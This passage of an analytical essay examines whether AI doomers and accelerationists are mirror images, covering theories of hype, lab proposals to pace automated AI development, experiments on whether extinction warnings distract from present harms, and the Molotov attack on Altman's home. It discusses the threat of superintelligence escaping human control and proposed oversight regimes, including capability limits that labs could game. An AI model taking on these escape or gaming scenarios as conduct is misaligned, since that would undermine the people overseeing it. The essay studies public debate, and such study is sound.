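Brennan questions how far doomers rely on this argument, replying that philosophers in these movements treat tiny chances of vast benefits as a paradox to solve, and that most people who worry about AI think the danger is likely and near. Someone can object to a 10 per cent chance of dying without appealing to a trillion future people. Many effective altruists also talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they refuse to follow an argument once it recommends something monstrous. Brennan admits that they find it awkward to explain why they stop where they do.

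The most extreme proposal on the doomers' side is a treaty, supported by Yudkowsky, that would permit military strikes on countries that develop dangerous AI, even if they have nuclear weapons. Brennan fairly points out that governments have weighed such risks since 1945, but a small error in Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger could make the policy far worse than the problem. The same is true of Andreessen's refusal to slow down for anything.

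Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for shared assumptions more systematically. They analysed a founding text from each of three groups: MIRI's *The Problem* from people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto from accelerationists, and the research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute, from scholars who study AI's present harms. They compared the texts on the future each describes, the social order it favours, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much freedom people have to change course.

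On the first three, the texts differ sharply. The MIRI writers put survival ahead of everything else and expect all of humanity to lose if a superintelligence has the wrong aims. They want an international "off switch". Andreessen wants growth and abundance, trusts entrepreneurs and markets to deliver them, and sees regulators as an obstacle. DAIR researchers want communities harmed by technology to help design it, to be paid for taking part in research, and to be able to refuse a system altogether. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that these are conflicting visions of who should hold power.

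Oldenburg and Papyshev do find a common assumption in the last comparison, where each text presents the future as more or less fixed unless readers adopt its remedy. But the DAIR text shares this assumption, so if it makes doomers and boosters mirror images, it makes their critics one too. They call the assumption "determinism", which seems too strong, since a doctor who warns that an infection will kill you unless you take antibiotics isn't a fatalist. They have shown only that people who write manifestos tend to recognise a single remedy, and one manifesto per group is a small sample even for that.

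### Who else agrees with whom

Doctorow and Torres both picture the debate as a map. Torres's is five feet across, with accelerationists and effective altruists about an inch apart and AI ethics, the study of harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, some three feet away. Doctorow's is similar, but he puts AI ethics "about a million miles" away. These distances depend on what the map's axes measure. Doomers and accelerationists are close together on belief in superintelligence, but on how strictly governments should control AI companies, doomers are closer to the ethicists than to the accelerationists.

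Torres illustrates the difficulty. By Brennan's account, they support a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. They also told Religion News Service that even if the race to AGI went as well as it could, humanity would end up "disempowered and eliminated". That forecast would make Torres a doomer in the strict sense. Unlike Yudkowsky, though, Torres blames the ambitions of the people who build AGI more than a technical failure to control it. If a shared forecast is enough to treat two camps as one, Torres belongs in the same camp as the people they criticise.

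*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues against sorting people into camps. It focuses on the division between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who fear losing control of it, so it doesn't directly test the comparison between doomers and boosters. But its method also applies to doomers and boosters. The paper lists questions on which people disagree, such as whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether AI companies' power is undemocratic, and whether developers should publish their most capable models. Many people give combinations of answers that fit neither stereotype.

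Bristow and colleagues also point to groups that a two-sided picture leaves out, including open-source programmers and followers of "d/acc", who want to speed up defensive technologies in particular. The two groups of researchers they discuss support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the disagreement between these researchers stems from different estimates of how likely an AI is to escape human control. Scholars of present harms think the chance is negligible, at least in the foreseeable future, and so does Andreessen.

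In May 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a different pairing, between hard accelerationists and anti-AI leftists, who he says both deny that AI is transformative. Statements by Andreessen and Doctorow fit this pairing well enough. Andreessen calls AI a computer program like any other, and Doctorow calls language models "spicy autocomplete". Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, summarizes his view as being that AI will "expand human capability rather than replace it". Many left-wing critics of AI would accept that as a description of what a tool can do, if not of what employers will do with it.

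Earlier in 2026, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that the left as a movement had largely refused to engage seriously with the technology. A furious reply in Aftermath rejected the suggestion that leftists dislike technology. Its author wrote that every leftist they know loves high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and objected to treating generative AI as the only technology that matters. That distinction is sensible, but people who love other technologies can still misjudge what AI will be able to do.

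Ball's pairing has the same weakness as the one it competes with. Andreessen thinks AI could help cure every disease, which is transformative in any ordinary sense, but he denies that it will act on its own account. Doctorow considers much of what companies sell as AI to be harmful or useless. They agree on one question and little else, but a critic who focused on that question could call them mirror images.

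### Amodei on prophets

Amodei belongs to both camps or to neither, since he warns of catastrophe and also promises extraordinary benefits. He makes the critics' complaint himself in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because he disliked how many public figures in AI risk, and leaders of AI companies, talked about them. They sounded to him like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms.

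*The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, makes the matching complaint about fear. It warns against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI's risks. It says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. It doesn't extend this criticism to everyone who worries about AI, and says that many people have studied the risks soberly for years.

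Amodei can belong to both camps because he is hopeful about one future and afraid of another, and he thinks that what people do in the next few years will help decide which one happens. Belonging to both would be hard if the camps felt differently about the same future. Yudkowsky has the same hope and fear, but the two men disagree about how likely it is that anyone could build a superintelligence safely with present methods.

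Critics needn't take Amodei at his word. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company", and several of its founders and early backers had ties to effective altruism. Disclaiming religion is also easy, as Andreessen showed when he rejected both Utopia and Apocalypse. Amodei warns against talking about AI in science-fiction terms, yet he opens his 2026 essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, and he took the title of his earlier essay from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over everyone. Readers will learn more about how he thinks from the limits on intelligence he lists and his reasons for expecting AI to get around some of them.

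## Whether warnings of catastrophe advertise AI or distract from present harms

Amodei warns that AI could cause a catastrophe while running a company that sells it, and many critics suspect that the warnings help the sales. In an April 2026 essay excerpted in Feedbagel's *Cory Doctorow's Critique of AI Doomerism*, Doctorow called worrying about intelligent machines "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". The critics' fifth premise, that the shared picture of AI distorts public debate, relies on both charges. Critics claim that fear helps sell AI and that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, but either claim could be true without the other.

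### Criti-hype

The idea that fear sells technology owes much to Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats inflated claims about a product but presents them as threats. One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that relied on social media companies' own claims about how well they could manipulate users. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to AI.

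*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains how criti-hype can produce bad law, taking as its example software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use it to identify dissidents in public with great accuracy. A law based on that fear might restrict the software at protests but still let employers reject applicants because of its guesses. Something similar nearly happened in Europe, where early drafts of the AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation until campaigners drew attention to the harm existing systems do.

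But a warning is criti-hype only if the claim it accepts is inflated. Someone who warned in 1945 that an atomic bomb could destroy a city was not hyping the bomb, because it could. Critics therefore have to show that AI can't do what the doomers fear before they can call the fear hype. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of a book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues that their account of AI's abilities would have been accurate in 2020 but hasn't been updated since. Now that AI does original work in mathematics, nobody can dismiss a claim about its abilities just because a company wants people to believe it.

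### "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster"

This is the slogan *The AI Con* (2025) uses for the relationship between the camps. In *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a KQED podcast interview, Bender calls doomerism "another kind of AI hype", because anyone who says a system is powerful enough to kill us all is also saying that it is very powerful. She says both camps believe that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will kill us or solve our problems. Hanna adds that many of them move in the same circles, and that people trying to make AI safe often work in the industry that builds it.

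Yudkowsky and Soares campaign for a treaty because they think governments can still prevent superintelligence, so "inevitable" does not describe their view. The word fits Amodei better, because he argues that rival firms would go ahead anyway.

The same distinction applies to another of the book's complaints, quoted in the design magazine Eye. Bender and Hanna write that people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" ought to be campaigning to cut carbon emissions, but instead there is "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy. This is a fair criticism of executives who signed the 2023 warning about extinction and went on training bigger models, but it makes little sense when applied to people who want to ban those models, since a ban would also reduce energy use.

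The science writer Adam Becker makes a version of the argument that does apply to Yudkowsky and Soares. His review of their book, published in The Atlantic in September 2025, was headlined *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*. A useful idiot sincerely believes in one cause while unknowingly serving another. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares are not trying to sell anything, but their warnings make the industry's product sound more powerful than it is. Becker objects to that effect, so their sincerity does not answer him.

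Blix and Glimmer, who are among the industry's fiercest critics, write in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that identifying hype, including "declaring AI doomerism advertising", falls "woefully short" as a way to understand what is going on. They have in mind people who lose visas because an AI tool flagged something they said, and workers who lose jobs. These harms can happen whether or not a technology's makers exaggerate what it can do.

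### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers the most detailed theory of how fear and promise could sell the same product. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints the people who try it. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check that promise now, so investors can remain excited for years.

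According to the theory, nine kinds of uncertainty keep the excitement going. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. This vagueness lets different investors imagine different rewards. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, which it and Microsoft had reportedly defined as at least $100 billion in profits.

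Fear of AI makes the technology seem urgent and lets company leaders present themselves as humanity's guardians. It can also create a market for a remedy. Altman has warned of AGI's dangers and helped found Worldcoin, which offers a system for identity and finance in the age of AI. Governments are another possible market. If military planners compare AGI to nuclear weapons and expect an arms race with China, the companies that might build AGI become strategic assets.

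Belsunces Gonçalves illustrates this theory with statements from industry leaders but does not test it, for instance by comparing investment before and after prominent warnings. Parts of the theory are also doubtful. Promises about AGI are harder to check than a car's mileage, but some include dates. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and three thousand days from then is December 2032. Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that talk of existential risk "reinforces calls for unregulated progress", but many of the people who talk most about that risk want strict regulation or a ban.

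### What an advertiser would ask for

If warnings of catastrophe are advertising, most of the people who issue them should have AI to sell. They should ask for rules that keep their own products on the market and, ideally, burden their competitors. The warnings should also bring them customers, investors or political favours.

Danger helps sell some products. Makers of hot sauce put skulls on the label because customers are paying for strength, and danger is a sign of it. A warning that AI may soon be cleverer than any human resembles the skull, because it suggests that AI is powerful. But when Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody knows how to give such a machine the right aims, they are describing a defect, like faulty brakes in a car, which a company wouldn't advertise.

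Several groups of people put forward proposals in 2025 and 2026 that allow a comparison.

| Who is warning | Commercial stake in AI | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | None as sellers of AI | An international ban on superintelligence |
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | They work for AI companies | Tools to slow automated AI development |
| Amodei | Runs Anthropic | Legal controls on leading labs, but no general pause |
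| Altman and Brockman | Run OpenAI | Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability |

Yudkowsky and Soares fit the predictions worst. Their institute has no AI product, and the ban they propose would end the research that the leading companies are raising money for. They do benefit from fear, since frightened people buy their book and may donate to their institute, but that doesn't show that their warnings advertise AI.

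The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is harder to interpret. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers. A slowdown could lower the value of those shares, or raise it if competitors were kept from catching up.

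Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require the leading labs to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work on their premises. The government could block dangerous training runs. A lab with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

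According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks wants less regulation of AI and Bender and Hanna want more, but all three suspect that the companies benefit from the alarm.

Whether he is right depends on the details of each rule. If testing cost every lab $50 million a year, a company that earns $20 billion would spend 0.25 per cent of its revenue on it, while one that earns $200 million would spend 25 per cent. A fixed cost like this protects large companies from small ones. Anthropic would also find the rule about evaluators easy to follow, because it had already given METR's staff access much like an employee's, according to its own *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026).

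The waiting period, by contrast, would not extend a leading lab's advantage. Suppose one lab is four months ahead of another, and each must wait three months when it reaches a certain level. If both comply, the leader stays four months ahead. If the second lab is in a country that ignores the rule, the lead shrinks to one month. A power to block dangerous training would probably affect the most advanced lab first. The term "regulatory capture" therefore describes only the rules in Amodei's plan that could entrench Anthropic, not those that could seriously harm it.

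Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on 30 November, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, as a measure.

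This proposal comes closest to what Bender and Hanna describe, since a company that asks for limits on how far its product may surpass humanity is also praising the product. But a limit could also constrain OpenAI. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that labs could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. Unlike advertising, a working limit needs a reliable measure. A critic could still suspect each company of favouring the measure that suits it best.

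The industry's behaviour is the best evidence against the claim that fear of AI is good for business. Andreessen, who invests heavily in AI, calls the fear superstitious and campaigns against it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) mentions several new political action committees that aim to elect American legislators inclined not to regulate AI. If investors thought public alarm raised the value of their companies, they would have less reason to spend money resisting its political consequences.

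### Motive and effect

Someone can advertise AI without meaning to. The best example, and strong support for Becker's argument, is Yudkowsky, who by Altman's account helped inspire OpenAI. But Yudkowsky's readers in those years were a small group of technologists, some of whom wanted to build AGI themselves. They may have accepted his view of how powerful AI could become without accepting his conclusion. An insurance company deciding whether to buy a chatbot has little reason to do the same.

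A warning can serve the interests of the person giving it and still be true. A company that sells smoke alarms has a financial reason to frighten homeowners, but houses do burn down. Even if Amodei cared only about Anthropic's share price, that would not determine whether his proposals for outside testing were good.

There is little evidence on how fear affects sales of AI. Tully and colleagues found that consumers who knew less about AI felt more awe and more fear, and were keener to use it. This suggests that fear doesn't necessarily put customers off, but it doesn't show that fear attracts them, since awe could explain their enthusiasm. A better test would be to show some customers warnings of extinction and others ordinary advertisements, then compare what the two groups buy.

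### How one worry could crowd out another

In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, Hanna and Bender claimed that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, and argued that AI policy should draw on relevant research, not on the industry's own papers. That summer the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* examines. On KQED, Hanna recalls a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. She thinks he should have asked about pornographic deepfakes, automated weapons targeting in Gaza and software that marks students' exams.

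A Senate forum has limited time, so extinction could displace other subjects there. But total public attention to AI can grow, so extinction can take a larger share of the discussion while present harms get more attention than before. For example, 100 news articles about AI might include 10 on extinction and 90 on present harms. If a frightening open letter doubled extinction's share to 20 per cent and the total stayed at 100, the number of articles on present harms would fall to 80. If the letter also made editors more interested in AI and the total rose to 150, that number would rise to 120. It would exceed the original 90 whenever the total was above 112.5, because 80 per cent of 112.5 is 90.

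Some make the opposite charge, that attention to present harms distracts from the risk of catastrophe. A commenter on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* recalls Yudkowsky complaining that small modern issues had "derailed" the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, each with different participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

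Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

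The table gives the average effect of the headlines about existential risk, compared with reading nothing. Immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (1–5 scale) | – | +0.25 (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (1–5) | – | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
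| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

Six of the seven numbers in the last three rows are positive, but they should be negative if reading about extinction distracted people from present harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

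Most of these effects could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold even if headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only the two results from the first experiment and the +0.25 in the third were clearly significant.

The only negative result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower. After the correction, it narrowly missed the threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The figures published for that experiment imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not one of half a point. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries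 About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls the study "rather definitive", which is more than mixed results on one question can support. Hoes says more carefully, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiments measured people's opinions immediately after a few minutes of reading, so they can't show the effect of three years of such headlines. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but regards the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as an open question.

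### Newspapers, searches and grants

Arvind Narayanan once thought that warnings of extinction were a distraction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him admitting that he "was wrong about the distraction argument", and that he had changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared. He also does not think that the coalitions lobbying governments have crowded each other out. He believes that campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, although they are generally unwilling to work together.

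The order came after months of publicity about extinction, and it covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts money and lawmakers' attention. She called the order "quite comprehensive".

Her own organisation's funding had grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave it $570,000 for five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it received another $1.33 million from Ford for three years, about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to DAIR, where Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have been made before the publicity. Nobody knows what either organisation would have received without it.

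Google searches followed a similar pattern. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose during 2023. In a simple statistical model that controls for general interest in AI, searches for existential risk had little connection with searches for most present harms. Copyright was an exception, since a one-standard-deviation increase in searches for existential risk went with a decrease of about 0.3 in searches for copyright. Yet people searched for copyright more often after the warnings than before, just as the number of articles about present harms can grow while their share shrinks. The model assumes that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year as eventful as 2023.

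Extinction doesn't seem to have dominated news coverage either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks in news stories from 27 countries into six groups. Harm to society came first, followed by legal problems and violations of rights, effects on people's thinking, and unsafe content. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental damage. Bender and Hanna could reasonably complain that newspapers neglect the energy and water AI consumes, but newspapers also give little space to extinction.

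*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) weighs evidence of this kind and concludes that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". That seems right for the public debate as a whole, but warnings of catastrophe could still distract from present harms in settings where time is short and a few people choose the subjects.

### Warnings that do not mobilise

Perhaps warnings of extinction don't distract people from present harms because they don't hold people's attention. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) mentions a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed, when asked, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the famous open letters and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation"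 were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to see which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This forced them to choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales did not.

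Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

The result is more credible because it was unwelcome to Trippenbach and colleagues, who want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe and warn fellow campaigners that their favourite message doesn't work. But the test ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message could still persuade some people, and choosing a message on a screen is much easier than writing to a senator.

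To explain the result, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The first suggestion is the weakest, because it relies on terror management theory, and a large project, Many Labs 4, failed to replicate one of that theory's classic findings. The third fits an exception they discuss. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, and they think this was because millions of viewers remembered bombed cities.

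They recommend campaigning about jobs and children, in the hope that the pressure will lead to laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. People who already campaign on those issues might welcome the help, or worry that their new allies will lose interest once they have the law they wanted.

This evidence counts against both of Doctorow's claims, because a message that doesn't interest most people is a poor advertisement and distraction. But investors and officials may respond differently, and they are the people deep hype is supposed to persuade.

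### A summit and an election

The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the best example of discussion of extinction displacing other subjects. Three of its four roundtables on risk were related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. People with other concerns met at the "AI Fringe" that Farrell described.

The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, and that existing national and international processes could deal with those better. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds their reasoning sensible, comparing the summit to climate conferences, which concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others. The comparison only partly works, because most countries already had laws on air pollution, while few had any on biased algorithms.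 Existing processes therefore offered less than the organisers implied. But the summit might never have taken place without the fear of extinction, in which case those roundtables did not displace a meeting about welfare algorithms.

Present harms still drew attention in the American midterm elections of November 2026, after more than three years of prominent warnings of catastrophe, including Amodei's call for a slowdown that September. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters also faced 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents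 cited bills, water and pollution.

Candidates campaigned on present harms such as electricity bills, choosing almost the same themes that had done best in Trippenbach and colleagues' test a year earlier. If warnings of extinction reliably crowded out such harms, candidates should have had trouble getting voters to care about them. The warnings don't seem to have helped the industry politically either. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* says that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour AI safety did well, but that AI probably didn't decide many votes outside some local contests.

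A few officials, advised by people who worried about superintelligence, chose the subjects for the Bletchley summit, whereas candidates in the election had to talk about what voters already cared about. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that officials and lobbyists largely determine policy on issues the public ranks low, as it still ranked AI in their 2025 surveys. Distraction is therefore most likely in expert committees, private meetings and the drafting of bills, where opinion surveys are little help in detecting it.

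The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide a new test of whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Members of Congress won their seats by campaigning on jobs, household bills and children, but the heads of the leading labs will ask them for laws about superintelligence. Researchers can compare how many hearings each subject gets and which legislation reaches a vote.

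## How the charge of religion is used in public debate

The critics' fifth premise is that doomers and boosters distort public debate. But calling people religious also affects the debate, and speakers do it for at least four purposes. Some want to explain why others hold their beliefs about AI, some want to dismiss those beliefs, and some want to blame the believers when somebody commits a crime. Religious writers use the comparison to warn people against worshipping something they have made. An explanation can be correct even if the belief is true, but a dismissal is correct only if the belief is false, and blame requires a link between the belief and a particular act.

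### Explaining a belief and dismissing it

In the Washington Post essay *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (2026) tries to explain why an industry of engineers now sounds so much like a religious revival. He argues that technology companies used to focus on means and that AI turned their attention to ultimate ends. His best evidence is that Yudkowsky, as a teenager, called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life" and a "temporary definition of Good".

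This quotation is very close to Tillich's "ultimate concern". Shullenberger claims that the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI share a "millenarian pursuit", but Yudkowsky's early writing is not enough to show that, and he later turned against building superintelligence. Shullenberger also points out that Yudkowsky never attended college and has no formal technical training. That is a reason not to take his word on technical questions, but Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, fears extinction too.

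Some people in the industry give a similar explanation. Jeremy Nixon co-founded A.G.I. House in San Francisco, whose early gatherings drew many founders and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a New York Times report quoted in New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026), Nixon describes meeting a generation of scientists who shunned traditional religion in favour of technology, after growing up with books such as Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion*. Nixon may well be right about why AI means so much to them, but it would be the genetic fallacy to conclude from this that they are wrong about AI.

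Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, comes closer to dismissal by describing doomsaying as "a faith in technology disguised as fear of it", since nobody has to answer a fear that is only a disguise. The blogger Matt Ball (2026), in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity*, doubts that doomers believe what they say, because "none of the AI End-Time Doomers have actually changed their lives". He says much the same of Christians who expect heaven but don't look forward to death.

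Some doomers have changed their lives, including Yudkowsky, who has spent most of his career on the danger. This helps against critics who think doomers who live normally are insincere. But to other critics, such changes make doomers seem like fanatics, because someone who gives up a pension and a family for the sake of AI looks more religious.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's offices soon afterwards. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026) reports that authorities allege he had travelled to the city to kill Altman.

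The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges* (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document on him. In the document's first part, "Your Last Warning", he allegedly argued for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. The document ends with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself".

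The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. Religion News Service reports 13 felony charges, including attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel, in case he had help (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*). A judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August. The defendant is presumed innocent unless convicted.

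His fear of AI is well documented. In a podcast interview recorded in January, he called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. Religion News Service also reports that he mused about violence against technology leaders on an anti-AI server on Discord, a chat platform. Within days of the attack, Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that, as he understood it, the man had sent 34 messages on the server of PauseAI, a campaign group, none of which explicitly called for violence, and had no formal role in the organisation. These accounts connect him with the doomers' ideas, but none mentions a leader encouraging him to attack anyone.

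### "An apocalypse cult"

On the day of the attack, Andreessen posted that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility" for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson.

When an admirer of a political movement commits a crime, blaming its leaders ordinarily requires evidence that they wanted it. Calling the movement a cult makes that evidence seem unnecessary, because cult members are supposed to obey. Manson is a poor comparison because a California jury convicted him in 1971 for directing his followers to kill, not for prophesying a catastrophe. Andreessen's claim about the law is also weak. Since 1969 the US Supreme Court has allowed governments to punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and a book that argues for a treaty does not come close to meeting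 that test.

Two days after the attack, police arrested two people near Altman's home and booked them for negligently firing a gun. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* counted this as a second attempt to target Altman and said that the doomers' followers were now acting on their ideology. But an OpenAI spokesperson said that the second incident had no connection to Altman, according to a Fox News report that Mowshowitz quotes. If so, only one man was behind the "new wave of political violence" attributed to the movement's followers.

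Mowshowitz also objects to a senior White House official who treated talk about the consequences of superintelligence as incitement. If that standard prevailed, nobody could safely say that AI might kill everyone, whether or not it was true. At least on the evidence about distraction, the charge of religion would then have distorted the debate more than the doomers' warnings have.

### Yudkowsky's reply

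Yudkowsky condemned the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), writing that he wanted Altman to have no fear of "fire in the night". He accepts that his own proposal involves a kind of force. Under his proposed treaty, governments would put the expensive chips needed for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. In 2023 he wrote in Time magazine that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argues that legal force is different from a petrol bomb attack because people can learn what the law forbids and avoid the punishment.

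He also argues that violence against individuals wouldn't work. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the company down tomorrow, its owners would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the company's rivals would buy its chips. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research wouldn't save 5 per cent of humanity either, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Only a ban that applies everywhere would help. He compares violence to a parent killing puppies because a child has cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, whether the parent is 10 per cent or 99.9 per cent sure of the diagnosis.

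He adds that many people in 1945 expected nuclear weapons to be used eventually if every country acquired them. They worked on agreements to stop the weapons from spreading, and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it.

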